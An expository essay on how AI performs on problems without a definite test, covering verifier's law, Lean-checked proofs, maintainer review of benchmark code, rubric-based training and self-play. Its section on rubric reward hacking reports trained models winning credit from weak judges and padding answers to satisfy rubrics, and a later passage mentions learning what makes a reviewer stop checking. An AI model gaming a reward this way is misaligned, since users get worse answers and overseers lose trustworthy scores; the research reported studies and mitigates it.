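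An experiment could test whether seeing designs helps to create clients' criteria. Suppose an architect shows each client two house designs, one with a sunny courtyard and one with a quiet study, and tosses a coin to decide which comes first. After seeing both, each client says what matters in a house. If their criteria existed beforehand, the courtyard-first and study-first groups should on average give the same answers, because everyone has seen the same drawings. If the first drawing helped to create the criteria, the courtyard-first group may care more about daylight and the study-first group more about quiet.

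The lists may differ only because the first drawing reminded people of something they already valued. The architect should therefore pool all the criteria that anyone mentioned and ask every client to weigh them. If the groups now agree, the clients probably already held the criteria missing from their lists and needed a prompt. If they still disagree, the order of the drawings has affected what the clients want.

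Research on constructed preferences gives reason to expect some effects of this sort. In 1971, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of bets such as a 35-in-36 chance of winning $4 and an 11-in-36 chance of winning $16, with a small loss otherwise. Many people chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one, so their two answers could not both have come from a single stored ranking. Slovic and others concluded that people often construct a preference when someone asks for it, and that the form of the question affects the result. People pay more attention to the chance of winning when they choose, and to the size of the prize when they set a price. They could see both the chance and the prize throughout, so they were constructing the weights they gave to these criteria, not the criteria themselves.

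Dan Simon, Daniel Krawczyk and Keith Holyoak (2004) came closer to the architect's experiment. Their participants rated the importance and appeal of features such as salary and commuting time, then considered two job offers. The researchers varied which job had the more attractive location. As participants came to prefer one job, their ratings of its other features shifted in its favour. This would not happen if participants had held stable values all along and only voiced them late, because a pleasant location gives no reason to care more about salary.

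Not every study finds such shifts. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate seven research ideas in each of two sessions, typically about three weeks apart. One idea appeared in both sessions, which the participants did not know beforehand. Their overall scores for it agreed only moderately between sessions (a reliability of 0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement). Yet the weights they gave to qualities such as originality and clarity did not change significantly. The repeated idea's position in the session and the quality of the ideas before it also made no significant difference.

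The data don't fully support the title's claim of drift. The average score rose by 0.44 points out of 10, but the uncertainty range includes zero, so the study is better evidence of inconsistency than of drift. The stable weights are evidence against the idea that people invent their values afresh each time. But the researchers supplied the eight qualities to rate, so participants could not add their own.

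A success criterion also includes a threshold for what is good enough, and that threshold can change while the rest of the criterion stays the same. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1,260,967 votes from a public website where people compare answers from two unnamed AI models. Visitors can prefer one answer, call a tie or vote that both are bad. The analysis covers only models that stayed the same from May 2023 to August 2024. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, against an average of 17.1% over the period. The share also rose among voters the researchers could follow over time.

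In their notation, a voter rejects both answers when

max(q_a, q_b) < r,

where q_a and q_b are the perceived qualities of the answers and r is the lowest quality the voter will accept. If the qualities are 4 and 6, a voter with r = 5 picks the better answer and a voter with r = 7 rejects both, though 6 is still better than 4. The votes fit this picture. In 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend, while rejections kept rising. Voters may have raised r because they had grown used to better AI, or they may have become quicker to spot flaws, which lowers q. Seeing a strong model in the previous comparison did not make the next verdict harsher, so any adaptation was slow. The records contain no text, so they cannot show whether voters also began to look for different things.

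These studies make it unlikely that people start with a complete standard and simply apply it. How much weight they give each criterion can depend on the question and on the option they are leaning towards, and the standard they consider good enough can rise with experience. The evidence that they create wholly new criteria is weaker, since most of the criteria they added late could follow from things they already cared about.

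A criterion can be both new and predictable. Few people know the product of 23 and 17 by heart, but everyone who works it out correctly gets 391. The composer's rule about distinct melodies worked in much the same way. Residents who have never considered whether a noise wall is worth losing a view may also be able to work out an answer from what they already value. The planner can treat that answer as something to discover if it stays the same whichever drawing residents see first, but if it changes with the order, whoever arranges the drawings has helped to decide it.

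## How well does AI do when a problem has no definite test?

AI models do a lot of useful work on problems without a definite test, such as giving medical advice, arguing about policy and writing software that other people have to maintain, but how well they do it is much harder to measure. Researchers can use a definite test to train a model on the results and count how often it succeeds. Without such a test, they need a substitute, usually the opinion of a person or another model, and much of the evidence is about how good that substitute is.

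### Learning from a test

Machine-learning researchers call a task verifiable if a program can score its outputs automatically and reliably, so a model can train on the scores. In a common training method called GRPO, the model writes several answers to the same question, say 16, and a program gives each correct answer a 1 and each wrong answer a 0. If 4 are correct, the average score is 0.25. The method adjusts the model so that answers scoring above the average become more likely and the rest less likely. Nobody has to show the model a solution or read its attempts, so the cycle can run very many times. But if all 16 answers are wrong, their scores all equal the average, and the model learns nothing from that question. McCarthy noticed the same weakness in blind search, which has no measure of partial success.

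The AI researcher Jason Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, made a general claim out of this. "Verifier's law" holds that the more easily a machine or a person can check solutions to a task, the easier it is to train AI on it, and that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify. Wei lists five conditions:

1. Everyone agrees what good solutions are.
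2. Checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. A machine can check many solutions at once.
4. The result of the check follows the real quality of the solution as closely as possible.
5. It is easy to rank many solutions to the same problem.

Simon's first characteristic requires only a definite criterion that a machine can apply. Wei's first condition is closer to Rittel and Webber, because it requires agreement about what counts as good. The second and third conditions are about speed, which Simon covered in his sixth characteristic by requiring a practicable amount of computation. The fourth is looser than Simon's criterion, because it allows a measure that only correlates with success. That looseness causes much of the trouble with training on open-ended tasks. The fifth provides the measure of progress that McCarthy missed.

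Wei's main example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model proposes changes to a program, an automatic evaluator scores the results, and the best programs become starting points for further changes. One of its problems was to find the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven hexagons with sides of length 1. A computer can check that the small hexagons don't overlap and then measure the big one. Even a tiny improvement raises the score, such as shortening the big hexagon's side from 3.95 to 3.94. The solution doesn't have to work for any other problem. Wei remarks that this looks like overfitting, which is normally a fault in machine learning, but here the goal is to solve a single unsolved problem.

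The evidence for the law is weaker than it looks. Wei points out that most proposed benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them. But he adds that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular, so few such benchmarks exist for comparison. The words "possible to solve" also make the law difficult to refute. Factoring the 2,048-bit number in the RSA challenge has the first four properties, but nobody has done it. It lacks the fifth, because a wrong guess gives almost no information about the right factor. The law is still plausible as a claim about what makes training easy.

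A task can also be hard to verify without being a matter of taste. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in seconds, but researchers would need a trial lasting years to find out whether it benefits people in general. For some tasks, they can prepare a quick check beforehand, such as an answer key or a set of test cases. Such a check would not get the commuters and the families to agree on what a home is worth.

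### The Riemann hypothesis

In mathematics the test can be complete, because a proof assistant such as Lean is a program that checks every step of a proof written in its language. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) contrasts this with the usual experience of mathematicians, who check their work again and again and may still find a tiny error that undoes it. The Riemann hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about where a certain function equals zero, which determines how regularly the prime numbers are distributed. In *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, Loeffler and Stoll (2025) describe adding the theory of this function to Lean's library, along with a formal statement of the hypothesis.

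The test for success therefore existed before anyone had a proof. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis found with Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, which would take about 590 days to read at one line a second for eight hours a day. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

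People still had to check that the formal statement meant what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. That is a far smaller job than reading the proof, and they could do it without knowing how Claude had found the proof or whether it reasoned like a mathematician. Claude had help with the search, though. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Alpöge as saying he guided the approach until Claude pulled ahead near the end.

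Even a complete test covers only the question it was built for. Five days after the first proof, a version with 76,000 lines appeared. Lean accepts both, but a mathematician who wants to understand why the hypothesis is true will much prefer the one that is over 200 times shorter. Lean also could not determine who deserved the credit in a dispute in September 2026. OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, hours after the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had posted about related work with Alpöge. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) says Lean played a major role in both projects. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that Buckmaster accused OpenAI of taking up the method after hearing about the unpublished work, and that OpenAI denied having seen it.

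### When code passes the tests

One of Wei's examples of a task that is easy to check is writing the code for a website like Instagram. It takes a team of engineers years, but any layperson can quickly see whether the site works. But the people who maintain a program also have to be able to read a change, and the change has to suit the rest of the code.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared automated tests with human review in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). SWE-bench Verified is a collection of 500 problems that users reported to open-source software projects, and a solution counts as correct if it passes automated tests. METR asked four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, to review 296 AI-written changes without telling them who or what had written each one. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of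 the changes that had passed the tests.

METR also showed the maintainers 47 changes that people had written and the projects had accepted years before, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore treated 68% as full marks, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 34/68 = 50%. Even after this adjustment, the models scored 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automated tests.

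Only part of that gap comes from standards that are hard to write down. The maintainers rejected some changes for bad style or for ignoring the project's conventions. They rejected others because the change had not fixed the problem or had broken something else, which better tests could have caught. Automated tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* notes that programmers write many tests to validate one specific change, so the tests may reject a different solution that works just as well. METR checked 27 problems for this and found only one where the tests had rejected a valid solution.

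The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer usually revises a change after the maintainer comments on it, so METR doesn't conclude that AI is incapable of writing acceptable code. An earlier METR comparison tested a single model on 18 tasks with much larger changes, which METR's own staff reviewed. In the newer study, METR found some evidence that acceptance by maintainers was improving more slowly than test scores, but the difference wasn't significant when it included only models that had been the best of their time.

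The newest of these models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from 2025. A more recent benchmark, from June 2026, comes from Cognition, which makes an AI programmer. Hyrax's *FrontierCode* (2026), a post on a software vendor's blog, reports that on the benchmark's hardest subset of tasks, the best model wrote changes that maintainers would accept in 13.4% of cases. That figure is weak evidence of how models do on routine changes, and stronger models have come out since.

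### Who marks a dilemma?

*Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (Li, Kargupta and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) directly compared many kinds of problem. The study collected about 192,000 reasoning traces from 18 models and 1,346 traces of people thinking aloud. A model's reasoning trace is the text it writes while working towards an answer. The study sorts problems along Jonassen's scale, from algorithms and story problems to design and dilemmas.

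The 16 models that worked with text had an average accuracy of 62.4% on well-structured problems, 51.7% on intermediate ones such as finding a fault, and 57.5% on ill-structured ones. So accuracy did not fall steadily as structure decreased. The averages also hide a large difference between strong and weak models. The table gives the two most accurate models and the two smallest, with each figure averaged over three types of problem:

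| Model | Well-structured | Ill-structured |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.2% | 89.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.0% | 84.7% |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 48.5% | 10.2% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 44.2% | 9.9% |

The five most accurate models all scored higher on the ill-structured problems. Taken at face value, this contradicts the idea that AI does poorly whenever a problem has no definite test.

But "accuracy" means something different in the two columns. For an algorithm, the researchers had the correct answer. Where there was no known answer, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write one and used GPT-4.1 to compare it with the tested model's answer. An answer passed, roughly, if GPT-4.1 rated it at least as good as Claude's. This may be why the models did so well on dilemmas, where the average was 69.8%, higher than for any other type on the scale except story problems. The study defines a dilemma as a problem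 with no solution that satisfies every side. A model can pass by writing a sensible discussion that GPT-4.1 rates well, and the test doesn't check whether the opposing sides would accept the answer.

The comparison with people is more about how they reasoned than how well they did. Li and colleagues wrote 30 problems, ten of each kind, and gave them to 15 of the models and to people recruited online. GPT-4.1 then rated every trace from 0 to 2 on 28 elements of reasoning, including how far the solver set and adjusted goals. Adjusted for length, people's rating for managing goals was 0.09 higher on ill-structured problems than on well-structured ones, while the models' rating was 0.39 lower. The models also checked their steps much less on the ill-structured problems, while people checked theirs only slightly less. Li and colleagues suggest that models monitor themselves less where they cannot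 recompute an answer, which fits with the models having learned to check their work from verifiable tasks.

That explanation is plausible, but the study did not compare models that had and had not received such training. The drop does not mean that the models ignored their goals, since over all 30 problems they averaged 1.21 for managing goals, compared with 0.79 for people. People thinking aloud may also leave out much of what they do, while a model writes out its steps at length.

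Li and colleagues then told models how to approach a problem. For a dilemma, the instructions were to identify the conflict, think of alternatives, and check the result for consistency. The accuracy of the five strongest models rose by 9.7 percentage points on ill-structured problems and by 18.8 on dilemmas, but by only 2 on design. The weakest models did worse on average across all types of problem, perhaps because following the instructions was too demanding. The gain on dilemmas may be partly an artefact, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote both the instructions and the reference answers. Models that followed the instructions may therefore have produced answers more like Claude's. People would have to judge the answers to rule this out.

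### Testing AI on city planning

City planning seems an obvious place to look for Rittel and Webber's wicked problems. In *Can AI Reason Like an Urban Planner?*, Deng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called UPBench from planning examinations and university courses in China and the United States. They tested 25 models on 405 scenarios. The average score was 89.6% at the "remember" level, 81.8% at "analyze" and only 37.9% at "evaluate". This looks like good evidence that models can recall facts about planning but can't judge plans.

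Scores at the benchmark's "evaluate" level don't show how well AI does on problems with no definite test, because the items ask for a technical term. One describes a city with several loosely connected centres, and the right answer is "Multiple nuclei model". This item has a definite answer and involves no choice between stakeholders. Most of the 25 models were also small, some with half a billion parameters, and the researchers expect the leading models to score higher. Even Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by Anthropic's standards, reached 71.6% on the American version of these items. The benchmark also doesn't show that practical planning is especially hard for AI, since the averages for its four areas of knowledge ranged only from 65.6% to 69.3%.

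In a scenario where preserving a neighbourhood conflicted with providing affordable housing, the models' written answers typically listed the relevant considerations and ended with a remark such as "the decision should balance all stakeholder interests". Deng and colleagues call this wickedness paralysis and see it as a failure of professional judgment, because a planner has to commit to a recommendation. Rittel would probably have had mixed feelings, because a model that announced what a home is worth would be passing off a moral attitude as expertise, as he accused planners of doing. But the evasive answer doesn't help a council much either. In the two-route freeway example, a useful adviser could say at what value of a home the better route changes, and let the council choose that value.

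### Training on written criteria

Developers don't only want to measure models on open-ended tasks. They also want to train them, and since 2025 they have increasingly used rubrics, lists of criteria like those a teacher uses to mark essays. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a model write between 7 and 20 criteria for each question in medicine and science. A second model, the judge, decides which criteria an answer meets. In the simplest version, the reward is

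r = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w_k c_k) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_k),

where c is 1 if the answer meets a criterion and 0 if it doesn't, and w is the criterion's weight. The researchers gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and the avoidance of common mistakes 0.9.

A rubric for a letter of condolence might have four criteria: the letter names the person who died (essential), recalls something about them (important), offers help (optional) and avoids the common mistake of telling the reader how to feel. A letter that meets all of these except recalling a memory scores 2.2 out of 2.9, or about 0.76. The model can use this score to train on such letters as it trains on sums. If the only criterion is "the answer is correct", the formula gives the ordinary score for a verifiable task.

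A fixed rubric and a fixed judge technically make a definite test, since they produce a verdict on every letter without anyone else's input. But the verdict depends on whether the judge finds certain things in the letter, while the writer's goal was to console somebody. Simon's chess program had the same problem when it played for a high score instead of checkmate.

Rubrics are a good enough substitute for a definite test to be useful. Gunjal and colleagues tested several versions of a small model on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. One version, trained on a judge's overall mark out of ten, scored 23.9%, and another, trained with rubrics, scored 35.9%. Since HealthBench also uses rubrics for marking, some of that gain may come from learning to satisfy lists of criteria. But in a separate experiment, training with rubrics also led to better results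 than training on the mark out of ten on a multiple-choice science test, where answers are either right or wrong.

Criteria written for the particular question worked better than a general list of virtues, such as "the response is concise", applied to every question. This fits Rittel and Webber's claim that every wicked problem is essentially unique. Criteria written by a model also worked better when the model was given a reference answer. Training with those criteria led to a score of 35.9% on HealthBench, compared with 32.0% when the model had no reference answer. Criteria written by physicians led to about the same score as the first (34.8%).

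*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a review of this research, describes work in which combining rubrics with verifiable rewards worked better than using either alone. Rubrics can help even in mathematics, by penalising faulty steps in a solution that happens to reach the right answer.

### Satisfying the rubric

A model trained on a substitute for quality may learn to raise its score without improving its answers, which researchers call reward hacking. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways this can happen. The judge may credit an answer with something it lacks, or the rubric may leave out something that matters.

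To study the first, they compared the judge used in training with a panel of three stronger models. With a weak judge on medical questions, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of the model's newly gained credits early in training and 65% by the end. In a typical error, a criterion had two requirements and the judge gave credit for meeting only one. With a stronger judge, the panel rejected between 15% and 21% of the new credits, with no upward trend.

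The second problem persisted even with a better judge. The researchers used the strong judge to train a model on medical questions, then asked the panel to compare its answers with the original model's. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions when it had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it did not. The trained model's answers were more complete, but the panel rated them as less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the weight in the rubrics rewarded an answer for containing something, so the model learned to add material. It is much easier to list what a good answer should mention than to list every way it could be misleading or long-winded.

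This doesn't prove that the training made the answers worse for patients. The panel consisted of AI models, and the researchers had compared its decisions with those of human experts only on single criteria, not on overall preferences. They also ran each training setup only once. Still, the same three models gave the opposite verdict without the rubric, so a high rubric score can't substitute for their overall preferences.

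Researchers are trying to make rubrics harder to exploit. *RubricArmor* (2026) starts from cases in which a poor answer got full marks under a rubric that a model had written directly from the question. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random part of the rubric at each training step, so that the model can't rely on any particular item. Leaving out 30–50% of the criteria worked best, and the method raised a stronger judge's scores on new questions by up to 7%. The gain is modest, and the method doesn't help with criteria that nobody has written down. If people revise their criteria as they see more outputs, as they did in the EvalGen study, a rubric written before training will miss some of what they would have asked for later, so somebody has to look at the new answers and update the rubric.

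### Was Simon right about the mechanism?

Simon predicted that computers would need no new kind of process to deal with ill-structured problems, and rubric training gives this prediction considerable support. Gunjal and colleagues used GRPO, which other researchers use for mathematics, and changed only the source of the score. The same trained model can factor a quadratic, plan a kitchen and write a letter to a widow. It also works somewhat like Simon's noticing and evoking mechanism, since what it has written so far affects what it brings up next. A neural network lacks the explicit rules in memory that Simon imagined, but language models still count against the view he was opposing, that ill-structured problems require something fundamentally different from what computers do with well-structured ones.

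Language models' successes on these problems are only weak evidence that any large memory would be enough. A language model's memory comes largely from human writing, in which people say what comforted them, what annoyed them about their kitchens and why they opposed a road. When the model writes a decent letter of condolence, it draws on a lot of information about how people feel and what they approve of, so its success doesn't show how well a system without models of people would do. To find that out, researchers would need to study systems trained without human data.

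The scores also depend on people. Physicians wrote HealthBench's criteria, and maintainers decided which code they would accept. Where no person was involved, Claude wrote the reference answers or GPT-4.1 compared them, but both models had learned from human text. Even when Gunjal and colleagues withheld the reference answers, human writing had shaped the model that wrote the rubrics, the judge that applied them and the model being trained.

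## Which tasks could a system without human models take on?

A solver may need a human model to judge a result, if the criterion depends on what people want, or to predict an outcome, if it depends on what people do. When a task has a definite test for solutions, the solver doesn't need a human model to judge them but may still need one to predict outcomes.

| | Human behaviour makes no difference | Human behaviour affects the outcome |
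|---|---|---|
| A machine can judge the result | Proving a theorem | Forecasting an election |
| People have to judge the result | Designing an ornament | Planning a transit network |

An election forecast has a definite test. If a forecaster gives a candidate a probability p of winning, and o is 1 if the candidate wins and 0 otherwise, a standard score is (p − o)², where lower is better. Giving the eventual winner a 70% chance scores 0.09, and giving them a 40% chance scores 0.36. A program can calculate this from the official result without anyone having to judge the forecast. But a good forecast depends on polls, past votes and other information about what people think and do, so even a short formula fitted to old polls is a small human model.

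The difficult part of designing an ornament, such as a carved pattern for a front door, is judging it. A program can make sure that the pattern is symmetrical and that a carver can cut it from one board, but whether the pattern is good depends on the owner's taste. People affect both how a transit network performs and how it is judged, since passengers decide whether to use it and residents disagree about what it should achieve.

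Games are hard to place in the table. A chess program may play against a person, but it doesn't need to model people, because a move that is good against every possible reply is also good against a human reply. This reasoning fails when several players can form alliances. In 2021, researchers at Facebook trained a program to play the board game Diplomacy using only games against itself. It was superhuman in a two-player version, but in the full seven-player game its style of play was incompatible with that of programs that had learned from human games.

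### Six questions about a task

Six questions allow a finer sorting. They draw on Simon's list, on Rittel and Webber's, and on the later evidence that people revise their criteria as they work:

1. Can people write the criterion beforehand?
2. Can a machine apply it?
3. Can a machine simulate the relevant part of the world without simulating people?
4. Would people keep the criterion after seeing a solution that meets it?
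5. Do the stakeholders share it?
6. Can people discard a bad result?

A machine may be unable to apply a criterion even when it is written down. A client can put "the kitchen should feel welcoming" in the brief, but only someone who knows how kitchens feel to people can use that sentence to choose between two drawings. People may also drop a criterion once they see what it permits. Several participants in the EvalGen study changed their rules after seeing more outputs. By contrast, mathematicians who find a proof ugly still agree that it proves the theorem.

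Being able to discard a bad result limits the damage if the people who wrote the criterion forgot something, but it does not make a human model less necessary. A bad proof can be discarded with only some electricity wasted, whereas people may already have lost their homes to a bad railway line.

| Task | Written beforehand? | Machine can apply it? | World without people? | Survives sight of a solution? | Shared? | Bad result discarded? |
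|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Packing problem | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Protein that binds a given target | Yes | Yes, in a laboratory | Roughly | Mostly | Yes, for binding alone | Yes, in a laboratory |
| Bridge part | Yes | Yes | Usually | Mostly | Mostly | Yes, before installation |
| House | Partly | Partly | Only structure and heating | No | Often, with one client | Only on paper |
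| Transit network | Partly | Partly | No | No | No | Only on paper |

The answers are rough and should not be added up into a score. A single "no" can rule out a task, as it does for the election forecast, where the only problem is the voters' behaviour.

### Spheres, proteins and bridges

The kissing problem is a packing problem that Isaac Newton and David Gregory discussed in 1694. The aim is to fit as many equal spheres as possible around a central one, so that they all touch it and none overlap. On a table, six coins fit around a seventh. In three dimensions, the answer is 12. Mathematicians also study higher dimensions, but know the exact answer only in dimensions 1, 2, 3, 4, 8 and 24.

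The test is short. Let x₁, x₂ and so on be arrows of length 1 that point from the centre towards the outer spheres. Two outer spheres do not overlap if their arrows are at least 60 degrees apart, which means that

xᵢ · xⱼ ≤ 1/2,

where the product on the left is the cosine of the angle between the two arrows.

*Finding Kissing Numbers with Game-theoretic Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Tao and colleagues, 2025) describes PackingStar, a system that works on a table of these cosines. One learning program adds a sphere by filling in a new row and column, and a second removes spheres that fit badly. Both receive the same reward, the size of the final table. PackingStar improved 15 records for the kissing problem and its variants. In 13 dimensions, for example, it found an arrangement of 1,146 spheres in which every cosine is a fraction. The previous best arrangement of that type, from 1971, had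 1,130. A computer can check all 656,085 pairs of spheres in the new arrangement, just as it can check the hexagons in AlphaEvolve's problem.

PackingStar relied on existing mathematical knowledge. For dimensions 25 to 31, it searched within the Leech lattice, a 24-dimensional arrangement known since the 1960s. The researchers also limited the cosines to a few values because large arrangements often use only a few. This knowledge is about geometry and doesn't depend on what people care about, so a system can use a great deal of it and still have almost no information about people.

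Designing a protein that binds a given target is a less well-structured problem. The usual measure of binding is the dissociation constant, which is the concentration of free protein at which half of the target molecules are occupied. Chemists can choose the required value in advance and measure the actual value in the laboratory. Computer simulations predict it less reliably, so a protein that does well in simulation may fail in the laboratory. A model of human preferences would not make the simulations more accurate, because their errors come from how they model physics and chemistry.

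A protein meant to become a drug has to meet more criteria. It may bind a virus perfectly but also bind something in the heart. A system could learn about hearts without acquiring a human model, since "human model" does not cover anatomy. But patients and doctors have to decide how much nausea is acceptable in return for a shorter illness. The task suits a system without human models as long as it is only to find a protein that binds a given target and avoids a given set of others.

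An engineer can require that a bridge part, such as a steel bracket, carry 1.5 times the heaviest expected load and weigh as little as possible. A program can then simulate the stresses in each design. The heaviest load depends on how people drive, and the factor of 1.5 reflects how much risk somebody was willing to accept, so both numbers already contain information about people. Once they are in the specification, the solver can use them without any information about where they came from.

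Occasionally this separation fails. The Millennium Bridge, a London footbridge, opened in June 2000 and closed two days later because it swayed from side to side. People walking on it had adjusted their steps to keep their balance, which made the swaying worse. No fixed load in the specification could have represented this, because the load changed as the bridge moved. Engineers needed a model of how people walk on a moving surface, but this human model was small and simple, and would be of little use for deceiving a reviewer.

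### A sum for the transit network

Suppose a city is comparing two plans for a transit network. Plan A saves 4 minutes more than plan B on each of 100,000 daily trips, but it displaces 300 more households. If the city decides that displacing one household is as bad as losing h passenger-minutes a day, plan A is better when

4 × 100,000 > 300h,

or when h is less than about 1,333. The city should therefore choose plan A only if it would displace a household to save other people about 22 hours of travelling time a day.

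The engineers can supply the gradients, the soil strength, the speed of the trains and the cost of the tunnels, but not h. House prices don't supply it either, because they record what buyers will pay for a home, and a family that has to leave its neighbours and change schools may lose more than that. These prices are also already information about people. The sum compares a daily saving with a move that happens once, so the value of h also depends on how many years of savings the city counts.

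Forecasting the number of trips requires the other kind of human model, because people may keep driving or move house to be near the new stations. If only 60,000 trips a day benefit, the ranking changes at h = 4 × 60,000 / 300 = 800. A city that sets h at 1,000 should then choose plan B, whereas it should choose plan A on the first forecast. The city can't find the right value of h by counting anything, but it can find out which forecast was right by counting passengers after the line opens.

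Companies face similar mixtures. Marx, Maia Avelino and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Have the Knowledge We Need?*, propose deciding how much to leave to AI by considering whether a task is routine, how serious the consequences are, how clear the goals are and how limited the options are. They would let an AI system that checks the paint on car parts decide and act by itself in normal cases, because it can only accept or reject a part and mistakes do little harm. When a company chooses the site of a new factory, they would have AI screen the locations while people keep control. The position paper illustrates the scheme with these two examples but does not test whether it leads to better decisions.

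Even the paint check may involve a human model. If inspectors labelled the training pictures, the system learns what inspectors regard as a defect. A scanner that simply rejects any scratch deeper than a set limit doesn't learn this. Marx and colleagues describe the goal in the factory example as clear and measurable, which is true if only the company's costs count. People in the neighbouring town may care more about lorries and water, so there is reason to ask separately whether the stakeholders share the criterion.

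### Four difficulties

Kumar and Garrabrant want more research on systems without human models, but in *Thoughts on Human Models* they concede four difficulties.

The most basic difficulty is usefulness. Even if a system could prove any theorem or manufacture objects atom by atom, it would not be obvious how people could use it to bring about a better future. In the early twentieth century, chemists at BASF tested thousands of materials to find a good catalyst for making ammonia from nitrogen. They could measure the yield without asking anyone's opinion. Farmers used the ammonia as fertiliser and Germany used it to make explosives during the First World War, but the test for the catalyst was the same for both uses. Every powerful tool, including steel and electricity, presents this difficulty, but a system that understood what people wanted might at least notice when a request was likely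 to end badly.

Another difficulty is that tasks carry hidden information about the people who set them. The rules of sudoku do not require symmetry, yet many published puzzles have their printed digits in a symmetrical pattern because people like how it looks. A system that practised on thousands of newspaper puzzles could pick this up. Kumar and Garrabrant mention work by Rohin Shah and colleagues on inferring preferences from the state of the world. In one example from that work, a robot finds an unbroken vase in a room where people have been moving about, and infers that they have been taking care not to break it. Such clues make it impossible to remove every trace of human preference, but they matter much less if the system learns only that people like symmetrical puzzles than if it learns what makes a reviewer stop checking.

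The third difficulty is specification, because people leave out things they care about when they write an objective. A planner who asks for the shortest average journey may get a network with no night buses, because the few hundred nurses who use them barely affect the average. Developers therefore like to give vague instructions and let the machine work out what they mean. Kumar and Garrabrant admit that it is hard to see how to automate this without modelling humans, so a developer who avoids human models loses a convenient way of catching omissions.

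The last is performance. Imitating some parts of human thought may be the best way to do certain tasks, and those parts may be hard to separate from human preferences. The strongest theorem provers rely heavily on human material, even though mathematics should be a favourable case for a system without human models. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes one that used a version of Google's language model Gemini to translate about a million problems, from school exercises to Olympiad questions, into Lean. To prove a hard theorem, it starts with a trained general model and trains it further on variants of that theorem, such as a version with one condition removed. Lean checks the proofs without human help, but people supplied much of what the prover started with.

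### Learning without human data

Researchers were testing how far a program can get without such material long before language models existed. According to *SPADE* (2026), a paper on self-play, the tradition goes back to TD-Gammon, which learned backgammon in the 1990s by playing against itself. AlphaGo, which beat a human champion at Go in 2016, combined self-play with learning from human games. Its successors AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero used no human games, and AlphaZero learned chess and the Japanese game shogi as well as Go.

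These later programs started with the rules and a neural network with random settings. For each position, the network produces a probability p for every legal move and a forecast v of the result, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. A search through likely continuations then produces improved move probabilities, π. When the game ends with the actual result z, training adjusts the network to reduce

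(z − v)² − Σ π log p,

leaving aside a term that keeps the network's internal numbers small. The first part is large when the forecast was wrong. If the network predicted 0.2 and went on to win, it is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. The second part is large when the network gave a low probability to moves that the search preferred. A better network makes the next search better, which gives the network better moves to learn from.

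AlphaGo Zero overtook the original AlphaGo after 36 hours of self-play, according to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026). Within hours it had rediscovered joseki, the standard sequences of corner moves that people had developed over centuries, and it also found strategies outside traditional Go knowledge. This suggests that much of what expert players knew was about Go itself, and a program could recover it without learning anything about the players. Self-play would not recover their views on which games are beautiful in the same way, because beauty doesn't affect who wins.

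The method now needs much less computing power. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a program to play an online war game in which players cannot see the whole map. It learned only from wins and losses, and training took seven days on four graphics processors. It then beat the two strongest human players, one by 189 games to 67 and the other by 32 to 18.

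Self-play has also reached formal mathematics. *Self-Supervised Theorem Discovery in a Formal Axiomatic System* (2026) describes a program that received formal rules but no human theorems or proofs. Whenever its search reached a new theorem, the program stored it as a goal for later practice and learned from the steps that led to it. It found tens of thousands of theorems and proved some problems that people had written as tests. This is good evidence that a system can learn to prove things without human examples, but these results are still far short of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Claude found the proof of that hypothesis that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in November 2026, but it had learned from a vast amount of human writing, and the mathematician Levent Alpöge guided part of the search.

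Games and formal systems have complete rules. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) describes a more ambitious experiment, which looked for skills that carry over to real-world data. It started with two small networks with random settings. One network writes short programs, a simple simulated computer runs them, and the other network learns to predict the output one byte at a time. The program-writer earns a reward when the predictor learns something from the output in line with its recent progress. Random noise earns little reward because it contains nothing to learn.

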